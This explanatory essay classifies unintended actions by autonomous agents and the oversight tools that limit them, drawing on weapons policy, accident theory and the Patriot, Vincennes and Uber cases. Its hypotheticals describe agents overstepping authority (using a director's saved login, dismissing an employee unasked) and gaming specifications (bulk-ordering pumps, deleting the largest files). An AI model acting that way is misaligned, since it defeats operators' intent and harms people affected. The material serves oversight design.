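# Types of unintended action by autonomous agents and the oversight each type calls for

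## What an unintended action is and how overseers can intervene

An autonomous agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal without a person choosing each step. Examples include a missile battery that picks its own targets, a program that trades shares, a warehouse robot, and a language model that can send email and run commands on a server. Sometimes such an agent does something that nobody who deployed it intended, such as firing at a friendly aircraft or deleting the wrong files. Its overseers then have to work out who or what should have noticed the action, and who or what should have stopped it.

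Official language also covers both monitoring and intervention. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI in defence and intelligence, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Monitoring is of little use if the overseer cannot stop the agent, and an overseer who sees no sign of trouble will not try to stop it.

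### What counts as unintended

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent its task and is responsible for it while it runs. An unintended action is one the operator did not mean the agent to take, whether or not the agent malfunctioned. For example, if someone sets an alarm clock to p.m. instead of a.m., its owner may oversleep even though the clock works correctly.

The US Department of Defense's definition of an "unintended engagement" can serve as a model. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines it as force used on people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend" to be targets. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The test is what people intended, regardless of whether the machine worked properly. A weapon that hits the right tank but also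 flattens the clinic beside it may have made an unintended engagement. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes the right files but also brings down the payroll system has taken an unintended action.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the think tank CNAS, quotes the 2012 wording, which covered only force "resulting in damage". Read literally, that wording excluded a missile that chased a friendly aircraft and missed. The 2023 text has no such condition, which is better for an overseer because a near miss is often the only warning before a hit.

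Other parts of the directive do not carry over. It defines the "operator" as the person who operates the weapon or platform, which is a narrower role than setting the task and answering for it. It also exempts cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and everything that is not a weapon system, so it would not cover a file-deleting agent on a military server. The 2023 text will probably change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That dispute concerns which machines the policy should cover, and the idea of an unintended engagement does not depend on settling it.

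The term "unintended action" excludes actions that an attacker steers, because the attacker intends them and, more practically, because they need different remedies. Unlike a faulty sensor, a hacker looks for gaps in the monitoring and may disable the alarm first, so an overseer needs cybersecurity and protection from tampering in addition to the other safeguards. The Department of Defense draws roughly the same distinction when it names unintended engagements and interference by "unauthorized parties" as separate hazards that designers must guard against.

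Unintended actions can't be cleanly separated from those an adversary causes. The Pentagon's definition of "failure" includes jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false data) and decoys as well as coding errors and human mistakes. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, borrowed the 2012 version of that definition, but the chart of causes in its *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists adversaries under a separate heading. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to the defense secretary that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into what looks like an accident, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In the first minute, an overseer may be unable to tell whether an agent has been hijacked or is malfunctioning,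 and should stop it in either case. The cause matters afterwards, when someone has to decide what to fix.

### Three control arrangements

Scharre sorts human control by what a person can still do once the agent is running.

In semi-autonomous operation, often called "human in the loop", the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before continuing. In supervised operation, or "human on the loop", it continues unless a person halts it. In fully autonomous operation, or "human out of the loop", nobody can observe a failure and correct it in time, so the error continues until the task ends or someone comes across the results.

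Whether a system is supervised or fully autonomous depends more on the situation than on the machine. In Scharre's example, a household thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is out. If the owner can check and change it from a phone, it becomes a supervised system, but only while the owner is looking. Similarly, a supervised language-model agent becomes fully autonomous when it works through the night while its supervisor sleeps, however the product is labeled.

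Official labels can mislead about human control. The Department of Defense counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person selects the target before launch, though nobody approves anything afterward. An approval protects against what the approver could foresee at the time, and a good deal of what happens during a long flight or a long task can't be foreseen. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people suppose it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy.

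People are more likely to overrate supervision than any other arrangement. A supervisor needs time to notice a problem, time to decide what to do, and sometimes time for the command to reach the system. Scharre describes a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, with a steering wheel in front of an inattentive person, and calls this "the illusion of control". The same wheel might make a slow car with an attentive driver safer. The department's definition of a supervised weapon provides the right test: operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon whose stop button works too late does not meet that definition.

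Scharre notes in a footnote that approval counts only if the person has enough information to decide and is not consenting as a formality. Even then, the person may learn of a failure only after the first wrong action, so approval may prevent only the second. He therefore treats the human as a fail-safe who limits a failure, without promising that a person in the loop will prevent one. UNIDIR is more doubtful, arguing that teams of humans and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

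### Damage potential

Risk depends on both the probability of a failure and its consequences. Testing lowers the probability, but seldom to zero. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code. Even at 0.1 errors per thousand lines, it would contain about 2,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. NASA did reduce the errors in the space shuttle's code to zero, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers. An overseer therefore has to assume that some failure will occur and ask how much harm it can do.

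Scharre calls that quantity damage potential, which is the harm an agent can do between the moment it starts to go wrong and the moment someone can correct it. It depends on the agent's inherent hazard, the delay between failure and correction, the speed at which the agent acts, its geographic reach, and, for weapons, the depth of the magazine. Inherent hazard depends on the task and the setting. A driverless car is less hazardous on a closed track than among pedestrians, and a weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser. Scharre wrote in 2016, when by his own account autonomous weapons generally did not exist, so his analysis concerns possible failures rather than observed ones. It also applies to other agents, because little in it is peculiar to weapons. Magazine depth limits how many times a weapon can fire, much as a fixed budget limits how many trades a trading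 program can make.

Using many copies of a system makes unintended actions more dangerous, because a flaw in one copy is probably present in all of them. Scharre therefore tells militaries to add up the damage that all the weapons of one type in operation at once could do. Ten copies of one program might well misjudge the same shadow in the same second, which ten human guards seldom do. A case Scharre uses to make a point about testing also shows how identical systems can fail together. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computer systems shut down, so a spare F-22 would have been no protection.

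A simplified formula puts the main ingredients together:

loss = h × min(r × T, C)

Here h is the harm from one wrong action, r is the number of wrong actions per second, T is the number of seconds from the first wrong action to an effective stop, and C is the most actions the agent can take before a cap, an empty magazine or the limits of its reach stops it. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities.

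Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 400 files a second, and a person needs 90 seconds to notice and stop it. By then, it has deleted 36,000 files. Even if the person needs only 45 seconds, 18,000 files are lost. If the operator has capped the agent at 1,000 deletions, it reaches the cap after two and a half seconds and the loss is 1,000 files, however slow the person is. Without the cap, the person would have to stop the agent within two and a half seconds to keep the loss that low.

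With ten identical copies, the uncapped loss is 360,000 files. A cap of 1,000 files on each copy reduces the loss to 10,000, and only a cap shared by all ten limits it to 1,000.

The arithmetic assumes that each action does about the same harm, which is often false. The first thousand deletions may include the only copy of the accounts, and when a missile hits an airliner, nearly all the harm comes from a single action. In such cases r and T hardly matter, and only a check before the action or a lower h can help. A cap of 1,000 deletions also interrupts a legitimate job that needs 1,001.

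### Tools for stepping in

Most common oversight tools lower one of the terms in that formula, and several, such as the alarm and the kill switch, lower T. The right-hand column below continues the single-agent example, assuming the person spends 80 of the 90 seconds noticing the problem and 10 stopping the agent. It shows the losses if each tool works as its designers hope, which it may not in practice.

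| Tool | What it does | Effect on the 36,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The agent must wait for a person's consent before it goes on. | No loss if the person reads the request and refuses; 36,000 if the person waves it through |
| Alarm | A monitor alerts a person when a measured sign looks wrong. | 12,000 if it cuts noticing from 80 seconds to 20 |
| Spending or rate cap | A fixed limit bounds how much the agent may use or do, in total or per unit of time. | 1,000 with a total cap of 1,000 |
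| Expiry | An instruction or permission lapses after a set time unless someone renews it. | 24,000 if permission lapses 60 seconds into the error |
| Circuit breaker | A rule halts activity automatically for everyone concerned when a measured quantity passes a limit. | 5,000 across all agents if the limit is 5,000 deletions |
| Kill switch | A control ends the agent's activity at once, whatever it is doing. | 32,000, because it removes only the 10 seconds of stopping |
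| Safe state | The agent goes into a condition in which it can do no further harm. | No change in the count, but no half-written index left behind |
| Undo | Someone reverses the action afterwards. | Close to nothing for good, if backups exist |

The kill switch works surprisingly badly here because most of the delay in stopping an unintended action passes before anyone notices the action. A faster switch would shorten only the last few seconds.

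The Department of Defense asks for several of these tools under other names. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. These requirements amount to an expiry, a geographic cap and an approval gate. The department also wants people to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

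### Five ways to lose the same files

Which tool would have helped depends on what went wrong. Drawing on theories of accidents and of AI safety, one can sort unintended actions into five types, though a single case may fit more than one. The same 36,000 deletions could come from any of them:

- Misidentification: the agent acts on a false picture of its target or surroundings, and takes the archive for a folder of temporary files.
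- Stale order: the agent carries out an instruction, or relies on a fact behind it, that was once valid and no longer is, and empties a folder that colleagues began using last week.
- Specification gaming: the agent satisfies the literal goal and defeats its purpose, and frees disk space by deleting the largest files whatever they contain.
- Interaction effect: several agents react to one another and do harm together, as when one moves files to a second disk and another, finding duplicates, deletes both sets.
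- Overreach: the agent pursues its assigned goal with access or steps that nobody authorised, and uses an administrator's password to clear a folder outside its task.

A cap on deletions would have limited the loss in all five cases. An approval gate would have done little to prevent the loss from the stale order if the approver also believed the folder was unused, but an expiry date on the order might have prevented it entirely.

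The evidence on how often such tools help comes from four domains, and different terms of the formula dominate in each. A single action by a weapon can do enormous harm that nobody can undo. Trading programs act very fast and affect one another. Halting a robot mid-movement may be dangerous because it drops what it is carrying, so finding a safe state is harder than cutting the power. A language-model agent can act through every account and tool it has access to, and an operator may run hundreds of copies of the same model at once.

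## How theories of accidents and of AI safety classify unintended actions

Psychologists and engineers were classifying errors long before there were autonomous agents to supervise. Each group divided errors according to what it hoped to change, so their categories overlap but don't match. The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case where a factory needs ten pumps and its purchasing agent orders 10,000.

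### The stage at which a person's action fails

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Norman (1981) defined a slip as "the performance of an action that was not what was intended". He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and traced slips to three sources. A person may form the intention badly, activate the wrong routine (or lose the right one), or trigger a routine at the wrong moment. Habit can activate the wrong routine, as when a driver who means to stop at the fish store follows the more familiar route home. Mode errors come from the first source, because the person has misread the situation. In one text editor of the time, a user who meant to enter the word "edit" as text, and typed it correctly, destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage because the program was expecting commands.

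Norman left out bad goals and bad decisions. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, covers them by checking intention, execution and plan in that order. If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the action was intended but did not go as planned, it was a slip or, where memory failed, a lapse. If it went as planned but did not achieve its aim, the plan was inadequate, and Reason calls that a mistake. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who applies the wrong formula for the dose has made a mistake. Violations are a separate category because they are deliberate, a distinction that *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* (2023) also draws.

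The pump order looks much like the 5-milligram prescription, and a clerk who typed three extra zeros would also have made a slip. But an agent's action involves two plans, the operator's and the agent's own, and the agent can carry out its own plan perfectly while departing from the operator's. Norman's mechanisms also describe human memory and habit, which a trading program does not have. Reason's ordered questions transfer better because answering them shows where an action went wrong and requires few assumptions about the mind behind it.

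### Dangerous commands and dangerous systems

Engineers more often start from the command. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method for finding hazards in a design before an accident happens. It models a system as a set of controllers, human or mechanical, that issue commands and receive feedback. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, list four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

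- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
- The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops a continuing command too soon or applies it too long.

An aircraft's automatic brake could do all four, by failing to brake on landing, braking during takeoff, braking late, or releasing early. Leveson and Thomas call the categories "provably complete" and treat an excessive amount as a subtype of the second. The pump order therefore falls under this subtype, whatever led to it. The list can be complete because it describes only the outward form of a command, but this also means it doesn't show what to repair.

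Leveson and Thomas deal with causes in a later step and warn analysts not to mix them into the list of unsafe actions. The list can include "Brakes during normal takeoff" but not "Brakes when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because the false belief is a cause. They give four general reasons why a controller acts unsafely: it breaks down, its decision rule is inadequate, another controller sends it an unsafe input, or its model of the process is wrong. An overseer can use these reasons more directly than the list. A wrong model leads to misidentification, and specification gaming is one result of an inadequate decision rule. None of the four reasons is specific to exceeding one's authority.

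The method also covers the people in charge. A flight crew can omit a necessary command by failing to switch off a malfunctioning brake computer, or give a wrong command by switching off a working one. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to apply STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose agents write its code. They questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with how fast agents act. They also found a named authority for widening an agent's deployment but none for narrowing it. They stress that these findings are about what companies have published. Someone inside a company may well have the authority to narrow a deployment.

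After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow began classifying whole systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In an interactively complex system, separate failures can combine in ways nobody expected. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. The chart in Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) places nuclear plants high on both dimensions. Dams are tightly coupled but fairly simple, universities are complex but loosely coupled, and assembly lines are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in systems high on both dimensions "normal" because he considered them inevitable. His critics agree that such accidents are hard to prevent but think he underestimated what good design can do.

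Perrow's dimensions suggest where to expect trouble, though they can't classify an individual pump order. A purchasing agent resembles the nuclear plant if its orders feed directly into other agents' forecasts and new orders follow within seconds. An agent that sends a clerk a list every evening is closer to the assembly line.

### Classifications made for AI

Early work on AI safety concentrated on how an agent learns. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, sorted research problems by their origin. Designers may give a system the wrong objective or one that is impractical to check often, or the system may behave badly while it is learning or when conditions differ from its training. *Building Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, used a simpler division into specification (whether a system pursues what its designers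 wanted), robustness (whether it copes with disturbances and unfamiliar conditions) and assurance (whether people can monitor and control it). The first two describe what can go wrong, while assurance is mostly what overseers do about it. Both schemes date from before companies routinely gave language models passwords and purchasing accounts, and neither has a category for agents that follow expired orders or exceed their authority.

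*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) starts from the damage, describing side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility, frequency and whether the agent can observe them. It too sets deliberate attacks aside. Reversibility helps an overseer choose between an undo function and an approval gate. If the supplier accepts cancellations, the factory can correct the pump order after placing it; otherwise someone must check it beforehand. But none of the seven properties explains why the agent ordered 10,000 pumps.

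*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) is Microsoft's classification of failures in current agents. It lists 27 failure modes and divides them into safety and security failures. It also separates modes found only in agents from those already known in other AI systems. To build the classification, Microsoft attacked its own agents in tests, asked teams across the company to refine the results, and interviewed outside practitioners.

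Security failures can occur without an attacker. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and dismisses the employee without asking. Bryan and colleagues classify this as a security failure, which they call "excessive agency". An overseer who left security failures to the company's hacking specialists might never consider this one.

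The 27 modes came from a failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts consider how each part of a system could fail. Carlucci and colleagues rejected that method for their own work because it is less suited to hazards that arise from interactions between parts. Microsoft's list includes several problems in groups of agents, such as one agent passing its bias to others, but none in which well-behaved agents cause harm through their effects on one another.

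Microsoft describes the first version of its taxonomy as largely forward-looking. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that a further year of testing confirmed some of that version's predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. Nearly all of the seven categories added in the revision involve an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a tool's description, so the revision improves the evidence on attacks far more than the evidence on agents that go wrong without being attacked. Because the taxonomy is based on analysis and deliberate attacks, it cannot show how often failures happen in ordinary use, and collections of incidents are needed to study that.

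### Cause, event and impact

An agent can delete a database for several different reasons, so the deletion is not itself a type of failure. Bryan and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, an agent has to keep adding entries to a database, storage runs low, and it deletes all the existing entries to make room. In the second, a user discussing a single record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the entire table. A clearer instruction would have prevented the second deletion. In the first case, the agent had correctly identified the entries it was deleting, so preventing the deletion would have required a rule protecting them or more storage.

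Politano (2026), in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, complains that companies often confuse causes, events and impacts when they list their risks. The cause is whatever starts the sequence, such as a missing identity check. The event is what the agent does wrong, such as making an unauthorised payment. The impact is the consequence for the business or its customers. Politano allows an incident to have several causes but assigns it one primary event, so that nobody counts it twice, and records every material impact.

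Politano argues that separating an event from its cause lets firms design controls against the event itself, whatever triggered it. That is true of a cap, but a cap only limits the event, and the same cause can produce another one later. The separation is also hard to maintain. Politano uses one name when an agent exceeds its limits because of an attacker and another when it exceeds them unprompted, so the name of the event still depends on its cause.

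Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, trace a failure back to its possible causes and forward to its possible effects. In their imaginary control tower, an AI system recommends a landing sequence that the air traffic controller cannot understand. The data may have been at the edge of what the system could handle, or small changes in the input may have kept altering the sequence. Afterwards the controller may ignore the system's advice, or follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues conclude that each mechanism and each effect needs its own remedy. For example, a wider margin of safety around the input data does nothing about a controller who already ignores the system's advice.

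The size of an impact is also poor evidence of its cause. Reason describes a "false symmetry" in how managers, journalists and lawyers view accidents. They presume that a death must come from a monumental blunder, but it may come from an ordinary moment of absent-mindedness. If pumps cost $400 each, the factory's order comes to $4 million instead of $4,000. If the supplier lets the factory cancel within the hour, the loss is close to nothing. The agent's fault is the same in both cases, and it is better to find it when the loss is small.

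### Five questions in order

The five types of unintended action are types of cause. An investigator can reach them by asking five questions, much as Reason does for human errors:

1. Was the agent's picture of the world right? If not, the action was a misidentification.
2. Was the order still valid? If not, the agent carried out a stale order.
3. Did the order as written capture its purpose? If not, and the agent met the wording while defeating the purpose, this was specification gaming.
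4. Did the agent stay within its authority? If not, this was overreach.
5. Would the agent have done harm acting alone? If not, the harm was an interaction effect.

The sequence starts with what the agent perceived, then covers its instructions, its methods and the other agents around it. The sequence matters because an early problem can look like a later one. For example, until investigators know that the agent read the stock figures correctly, they can't tell whether a strange order came from a badly written goal.

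The first two questions can overlap, because an outdated fact also gives an agent a false picture. The first question covers what the agent itself perceives or infers about its surroundings, and the second covers the instruction and the facts someone based it on. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the information was ever true. If it once was, as with an expired delivery address, the case falls under the second question. A misread stock figure was never true, so it falls under the first.

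The fourth question is about what the operator allowed, which may be less than the software permits. The personnel agent could use the dismissal function, but the manager had asked only for advice, so the dismissal was overreach.

### Five histories of one order

In each of the following histories the factory needs ten pumps and the agent orders 10,000.

*Misidentification.* The stock system writes quantities to three decimal places and reports a shortage of "10.000" pumps. The agent reads the point as a thousands separator and orders 10,000. Checking a second source, such as an equipment register showing that the whole factory has only 40 pumps, would have exposed the error. An approval gate might not have, because a manager who saw a shortage of 10,000 beside an order for 10,000 would have little reason to refuse. Microsoft now sensibly advises developers to build approval requests from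 the agent's actual tool calls and not from its own description of them, but here both would contain the same wrong figure.

An order can go *stale* before the agent carries it out. Suppose a manager instructs the agent in January to buy 10,000 pumps in April for an irrigation contract. The customer cancels in March, and the company then needs only ten pumps, for maintenance, but nobody withdraws the instruction. Checking the quantity against the old contract file wouldn't reveal the problem, because the numbers match. An expiry would have worked better. If the instruction had lapsed every 30 days unless the manager renewed it, the manager would have had to look at it again after the cancellation.

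In an example of specification gaming, the manager asks for at least ten pumps at the lowest price per pump, and the agent orders 10,000 because the supplier offers its largest discount on orders of that size. The agent has read the catalogue correctly, and the purchase is within its spending limit. The instruction is only an hour old, so giving it an expiry would not have prevented the order. A second measure, such as total spending compared with the maintenance budget, would have revealed the problem, and so would a trial run with a catalogue that included bulk discounts.

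In an example of *overreach*, an agent has to obtain ten pumps by Friday and may spend $5,000. The supplier can deliver by Friday only on orders of 10,000. The agent finds the finance director's saved login, uses it to place the order, and plans to return the other 9,990 pumps. The agent already had a spending limit, so writing one into its instructions would not have helped. The payment system had to enforce the limit, for instance by requiring a physical key that the director keeps.

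In an *interaction effect*, agents produce an unintended result together by following rules that would each be harmless alone. Suppose a purchasing agent orders ten pumps. A forecasting agent treats new orders as evidence of demand and doubles its forecast, and the purchasing agent raises its open order to match. After ten doublings, the order would reach 10,240 pumps, more than the 10,000 the supplier has in stock. The purchasing agent has authority for every increase, so a check on logins finds nothing. A circuit breaker that halted both agents after the third change to the same order would have left it at 80 pumps.

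As with the deleted files, a flat cap would have helped in all five cases, but a cap of 100 pumps per order would still let any of the five causes produce an order for 90. Even with a cap, someone has to decide whether to correct a number format, withdraw an old instruction, rewrite a goal, secure a password or separate two agents, and most of those repairs would be useless against the other four causes.

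### Where the sorting is difficult

Plain malfunction fits badly into the five types. Suppose an agent decides to order ten pumps, but a software fault adds three zeros as the order is sent. The agent understood the situation correctly, its instructions were current and well written, it used only its own permissions, and it caused the harm alone, so none of the classification questions would identify the case. Reason would call the same error in a person a slip, and Leveson and Thomas include it among their causes as a breakdown or a faulty implementation of the decision rule. Investigators who classified it as, say, misidentification would waste time checking the stock data. They should record it as a malfunction, outside the five types, and look for remedies in ordinary testing or in a comparison of what the agent decided with what it sent.

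Overlap is more common. Norman thought that most slips had multiple causes. In *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, a hospital study that used Reason's categories, some errors fitted more than one category, and most had several contributing conditions. The overreach history is also mixed. The agent used a login it had no right to use, but the manager had also given it a goal in which only Friday's delivery counted.

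In such cases, the rule is to record every cause whose removal would have prevented the action. Without the director's login, the agent could not have placed the order, and it presumably would not have tried if the instruction had said "ten pumps and no more". The rule applies only to malfunctions and to faults that the questions reveal, because otherwise the supplier's full warehouse would also count as a cause.

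Taken literally, the rule fails when two causes are each enough to produce the action. Suppose January's order for 10,000 pumps still stands and the agent also misreads the shortage as 10,000. Removing just one fault would not have prevented the order, so neither passes the test and investigators would record nothing. They should then check whether removing both faults would have prevented the order and, if so, record both.

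Intention can be hard to establish after the fact. The manager who asked for the lowest price per pump may never have thought about an upper limit, and after a $4 million purchase almost anyone would claim to have wanted only ten. People in the same organisation may also have wanted different things. A warehouse manager, for example, may have welcomed a large stock that the finance department never wanted. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that users sometimes accept a side effect once they learn that it is unavoidable, so an unintended result may still be acceptable. Documents the operator wrote beforehand, such as a budget or a maintenance plan, are better evidence of intention than anyone's memory. If there are none, investigators may have to record the intention as unknown.

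Two careful investigators could still disagree, particularly about the purpose behind an order. Carlucci and colleagues likewise expect that different analysts applying their methods to the same sources would plausibly find different hazards. The methods are meant to make such judgements open to inspection. An investigator using the five questions can make their own judgements open to inspection by writing down each answer and the log entry or document that supports it.

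## Accident investigations: acting on the wrong target

Official accident investigators already work much like this. They collect recordings, wreckage and witness statements, then reconstruct what the machine registered, what its operators saw and what each did next. A good reconstruction can establish which causes combined in one accident, but not how often they combine, because nobody opens an inquiry until something has gone wrong. A missile battery that mistakes an airliner for a missile and corrects itself ten seconds later may leave no report.

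Even the list of causes depends partly on where the investigators stop. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, criticizes traditional inquiries for explaining accidents as a chain of broken parts and human errors, and for stopping once they reach one. In 2003, an American missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. US Central Command attributed the mistake to a failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which shared evidence with the American investigators, named eight contributory factors, including the transponder. The two findings are compatible, but someone who read only the American one might repair the transponders and leave the other seven factors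 unaddressed.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In the 2003 Iraq war, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a chain of events that starts before takeoff, when the Tornado's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a device that automatically answers a coded radio query, passed a test by ground crew. The board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the device answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the navigator, who checked the switches at the right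 times, had no reason to suspect a fault.

The Patriot battery was still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They also had no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and could query aircraft only in the encrypted Mode 4.

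The Tornado was returning from Iraq and began its descent into Kuwait at the published speed and height. The planners who wrote that procedure had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The descending Tornado met these criteria because its transponder was not working. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and the battery queried the track but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired within their rules of engagement, killing both airmen.

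The crew's decision was an approval gate, and it included a query as a check. But the computer had already used the missing reply as one of the features for classifying the track, so the crew learned little new from the query. A missing reply was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

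Mode 1 might have given the Patriot crew a second way to identify the Tornado, and the British board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF set, Mode 1 would have failed too. The air picture at battalion headquarters was a better check because it did not depend on the Tornado's transponder alone. The board thought access to that picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also thought waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. Patriot training, however, taught crews to engage early and trust the system.

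Less than two weeks later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The public record on this case is much thinner, partly because the Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied both shootdowns, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and crew training never covered it. An American aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy one.

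Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused any damage or loss of life, and the board called Patriot's missile defence overall a "substantial success". Hawley, counting the same events, reports that two of 11 engagements by American units were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the Army found unacceptable. Two aircraft in the coalition's 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005%. The lower rate matters to a pilot deciding whether to take off, but a crew member deciding whether to fire should consider the 18%.

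The board attributed the shootdowns to a mismatch between Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack, and conditions in Iraq, where there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The *Vincennes* case is a reason to be careful with that recommendation. On 3 July 1988 this American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner correctly. The system's recordings, available to Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and that its code belonged to an Iranian F-14 fighter.

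The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator apparently left the ship's IFF equipment querying the airfield after the airliner had flown out, and so picked up the wrong code from a military aircraft.

The supposed descent is harder to explain, because the correct altitudes were available on the ship's consoles. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew expected trouble from the air. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The displays also made altitude hard to track, because the large screens in the command centre didn't show it. An officer had to read it repeatedly off a small numerical display or take a colleague's word for it. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

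So people misidentified the aircraft even though the machine's data was right. They made the final decision, as the Defense Science Board would later want for Patriot, and they overruled that data. A supervisor can correct a machine, or accept its correction, only if the evidence is in a form that a frightened person can absorb in the time available. Here a display of the aircraft's current altitude and its altitude a minute earlier might have been enough. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, which was nearby and following the same aircraft, judged it to be no threat, but that judgement played no part in the decision to fire.

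### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

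| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no movement into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated it as stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Treated it as stationary or as travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated it as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
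| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded a warning and began to slow gently |

The sensors first detected Herzberg when she was roughly 110 metres away, early enough for the car to stop. At 44 miles an hour, hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. Although she was crossing the road at a steady pace, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

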